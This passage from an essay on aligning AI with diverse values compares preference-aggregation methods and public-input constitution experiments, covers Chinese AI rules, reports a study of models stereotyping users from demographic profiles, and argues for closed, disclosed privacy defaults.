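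Averaging found a good compromise here because I had both communities score anonymous cameras highly. If A gave them 4 instead of 7, their average would fall to 5.2 and face recognition would win. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining scores that can give more weight to the people who are worst off. They raise each score to the power 1 − α, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/(1 − α). When α is zero, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, until it alone determines the result. In the example where A gives anonymous cameras 4, setting α to 0.5 is enough for them to beat face recognition again, by 5.1 to 4.8. A survey can't determine the right value of α, because α sets how much inequality the city will accept for a higher total.

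People can also gain influence over an average by exaggerating. If A's members reported 0, 2 and 10 instead of 2, 7 and 9, face recognition would win easily. Even if everyone answered honestly, a community could lose influence because its members tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, as people in some countries do.

Suppose that the scores for A described only its typical members, and that 30 per cent of A agree with B. They make up 18 per cent of the city, so 42 per cent of residents want face recognition and 58 per cent want no cameras. The city might also adopt a minimum set of rights that forbids identifying pedestrians by their faces unless they are suspects in a serious crime. This would rule out the third policy whatever its score.

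| Method | Original scores | With dissenters in A | With dissenters and a minimum of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Anonymous cameras | Anonymous cameras | Anonymous cameras |
| Majority rule | Face recognition | No cameras | No cameras |
| Separate policies | A: face recognition; B: none | A: face recognition; B: none | A: anonymous cameras; B: none |
| Average score under separate policies | 8.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

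The dissenters reverse the majority vote only if the city counts individuals. If each community voted as a bloc, A would still impose face recognition on everybody, although most residents oppose it. Separate policies also lose most of their advantage. Their average score falls from 8.6 to 7.2, barely above the 7.0 that anonymous cameras would give everyone, and the dissenters have to live under a policy they score at 1.

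Under the minimum of rights, each member of A's majority loses two points and each dissenter gains six. The minimum does less for people who lose an ordinary vote. With face recognition ruled out, 58 per cent of residents vote for no cameras, which they prefer to anonymous ones by only one point. The others lose five points each, as well as any protection from traffic the cameras would have provided.

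A council can protect a right by ruling out any option that violates it. Gabriel notes that it may be harder to make an AI system treat a right as absolute, because developers often train systems to maximise a reward. A system trained that way learns to trade one thing against another, and rights are supposed to prevent such trade-offs.

### Asking the public

Developers have started to ask the public how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After removing duplicates and unusable suggestions, the researchers had 275 statements to choose from. They then trained two copies of a model that differed only in their constitution, one with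 the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's.

The voting rule is meant to stop a majority from overriding everyone else. Software sorts participants into groups by how they vote, two in this case, then multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other wanted face-recognising cameras, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The researchers kept statements above 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent support in each group. Anonymous cameras with 80 per cent support in each group would score 0.64 and also fail, so the constitution would contain nothing about cameras. The researchers chose this cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

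*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because a bare majority could not get a statement adopted. Dissenters in community A would also be better off than under a vote by blocs, since the software would probably group them with B. But with only two groups, a religious minority of 3 per cent would hardly affect the score of a rule it found intolerable.

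The two constitutions had about half their ideas in common. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and the model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test. Its political opinions were slightly less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may want an impartial chatbot even if they aren't impartial themselves, so a model that follows their wishes won't necessarily reflect their views.

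Huang and colleagues left it to the model to decide how to trade conflicting principles off against each other. Their experiment therefore covered only the easier part of the problem, which is listing the values people want, and it did so only for a group of Americans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Both publics strongly favoured accuracy and safety. Germans were more cautious than Americans about correcting bias and about having AI portray the world as it should be, so even a constitution for "the West" would have to settle some disagreements.

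OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80 per cent of the time. But OpenAI used one of its own models to apply the Model Spec to the answers, so the figure partly measures how that model interprets the document. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes they wanted and rejected others. It acknowledged cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone" and raised the possibility of offering several defaults.

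The same participants also wrote criteria for a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 questions, in *CoVal*. They also published a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, some wanted it to point out men's power over women, and some wanted no moral or religious commentary. The criteria in the shorter version are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. They leave out the Islamic context, although it might matter most to people in Senegal.

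Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. It predicted how a new crowd would rank answers about as well as the full version did. We would expect this if minority criteria have little effect on an average, and it doesn't mean that the people who wrote those criteria cared less.

Other researchers are trying to record the disagreement. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries to who those people are and what they say they want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences vary more than the responses current models offer. Collecting more ratings won't fix that, because if every answer on offer tells the woman in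 Pune to decide for herself, raters can't reward a different one.

### Rules written by companies and governments

Anthropic's constitution of 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also included principles under which the model should prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience. These were well meant, but they treated non-Western people as a single audience, which would include both a Japanese atheist and a Nigerian pastor. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and includes the reasoning behind it. Under it, Claude should act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, which is close to Gabriel's proposal. It also contains a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Privacy is not on that list but is one of the values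 that Claude should weigh, so most of the disagreement about cameras would be left to the model's judgement.

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 so that people could understand and discuss its choices (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* now describes the Spec as an evolving document that combines background values with explicit rules. Some rules rank above others, and users can change a model's behaviour only within the limits set by the higher ones. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change higher-ranking rules. This protects those rules from a passing majority, but it also gives people the least influence over the rules they can't opt out of.

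China's government decides some of these questions by law. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold the "core socialist values". The twelve values include freedom, equality and democracy as well as harmony and patriotism. A German company could publish much the same list, but a Chinese developer cannot substitute its own interpretation of the values for the regulator's. The measures also require respect for people's privacy and reputation. A technical standard from 2024 makes the requirements more concrete, with instructions for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what a model generates and a separate bank of at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer.

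China's rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to step in when a user showed signs of emotional dependence, and would have banned them from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Yet Chinese respondents in the study by Ge and colleagues were much keener than Americans to feel connected with AI. A developer who wants to "align a model with China" could mean aligning it with what these respondents want or with what the government requires, and the two can conflict.

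Some Southeast Asian governments would rather not depend on American or Chinese developers. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* lists Singapore's SEA-LION and Malaysia's ILMU among the region's own models, and reports that Japan and Cambodia have agreed to develop a model for the Khmer language. These projects give people in the region more say over the training text and who rates the models' answers. But a model for the whole region still has to serve both Catholics in Manila and Muslims in Aceh. Its developers still face Gabriel's question, though for fewer countries, and a team in Singapore has no obvious right to answer it for Cambodia.

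### When a country stands in for a person

Adapting models to particular cultures is a popular use of steerable pluralism, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The main objection is that a model may replace the user's values with those of an imagined typical member of her group.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested for this with 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave seven models 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions: with no information about the person, with a profile that included details such as age, education, occupation and continent, or with a simulated conversation in which the person asked for career or investment advice. The researchers measured how well the model's answers correlated with the person's real ones. They also counted the people for whom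 the model's answers were closer to their group's typical answers than their own were. They estimated that another member of the same group would be closer to the typical answers about half the time.

The table averages the two kinds of conversation.

| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Pulled toward group, profile | Pulled toward group, conversation |
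|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

A profile improved the correlation for five of the seven models. The same five pulled between 55 and 83 per cent of people toward their group. Shuffling the group labels at random 10,000 times rarely produced a pull as strong, so the pull depends on the demographic details. The researchers conclude that the models became more accurate by stereotyping.

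I think the percentages make the models look worse than they are. If all you know about a man is that he is 45, has a degree and lives in Asia, your best guess at his opinions is close to the average for such men. That guess will be nearer the average than his actual opinions are, so an ideal statistician would score close to 100 per cent. A high score therefore mostly reflects how little a profile reveals about a person. The guess does harm when a developer treats it as the man's own view and the assistant advises the man on that basis.

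Zhong and colleagues are more hopeful about conversations, which reduced the pull toward the stereotype for every model. However, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, then had lower correlations than when they knew nothing about the person, so they had moved away from the stereotype without getting closer to the individual. The conversations may have added little information, because another model wrote them from the same demographic profiles. The researchers also tested four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three moved away from the group average. But that test measured only the distance from the group, not whether the answers suited the person better.

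The study also doesn't directly test adaptation by country. The profiles gave only a continent, so a Saudi and a Japanese person of the same age and education could have had almost identical profiles. Knowing the country would probably improve the model's guesses about the average citizen, but it wouldn't help someone who disagrees with the average citizen, and such people may be especially likely to ask for advice. The woman in Pune would have had less reason to consult a chatbot if she had agreed with her husband and both families. If mentioning India makes the advice less individualist, it moves closer to the views of the people she is arguing with. She might welcome help in keeping the peace, but the assistant can't infer that from her nationality.

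### Ask, adapt, disclose

The obvious remedy is for an assistant to ask her, before recommending anything, whether she wants to keep her job, keep the peace or find a compromise. This respects both an individualist who wants to decide alone and a collectivist who chooses to put her family first.

Asking users what they value works less well when the dispute is about somebody else. The father who wants his daughter's biopsy result could sincerely tell the assistant that his family shares everything. His answer would show what he values, but the record belongs to his daughter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* accordingly treats learning people's varied preferences as an intermediate step and does not recommend that models follow all of them.

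Developers could adapt an assistant's style to the user while applying the same rights everywhere. The assistant might speak more formally to an older man in Seoul, or suggest a less direct way to disagree with an elder in Jakarta, but refuse to open another adult's medical file in either city. Philosophical defences of a shared moral minimum give this division some support. A critic can object that the line between style and rights already favours one set of values. In a family that puts relationships first, sharing medical news may be part of being a family, so refusing to open the file is more than a matter of style.

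The best reply is that wrongly closing the file by default is easier to correct than wrongly opening it. A daughter who wants to share a closed file can open it, but one who wants privacy may learn that her file was open only after her father has read the result. Even with a closed default, she might give permission because her family presses her to, so the assistant should at least let her withdraw it without notifying anyone.

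Developers can also disclose the default. A published constitution does this in principle, but few people will read one before asking for personal advice. It would help more if the assistant briefly told the woman in Pune that it had assumed the decision about her job was hers alone, and offered to approach the question differently. Pedestrians have no such chance to correct the software in a camera above a crossing, so the city would have to publish how the software works and give them a way to object.
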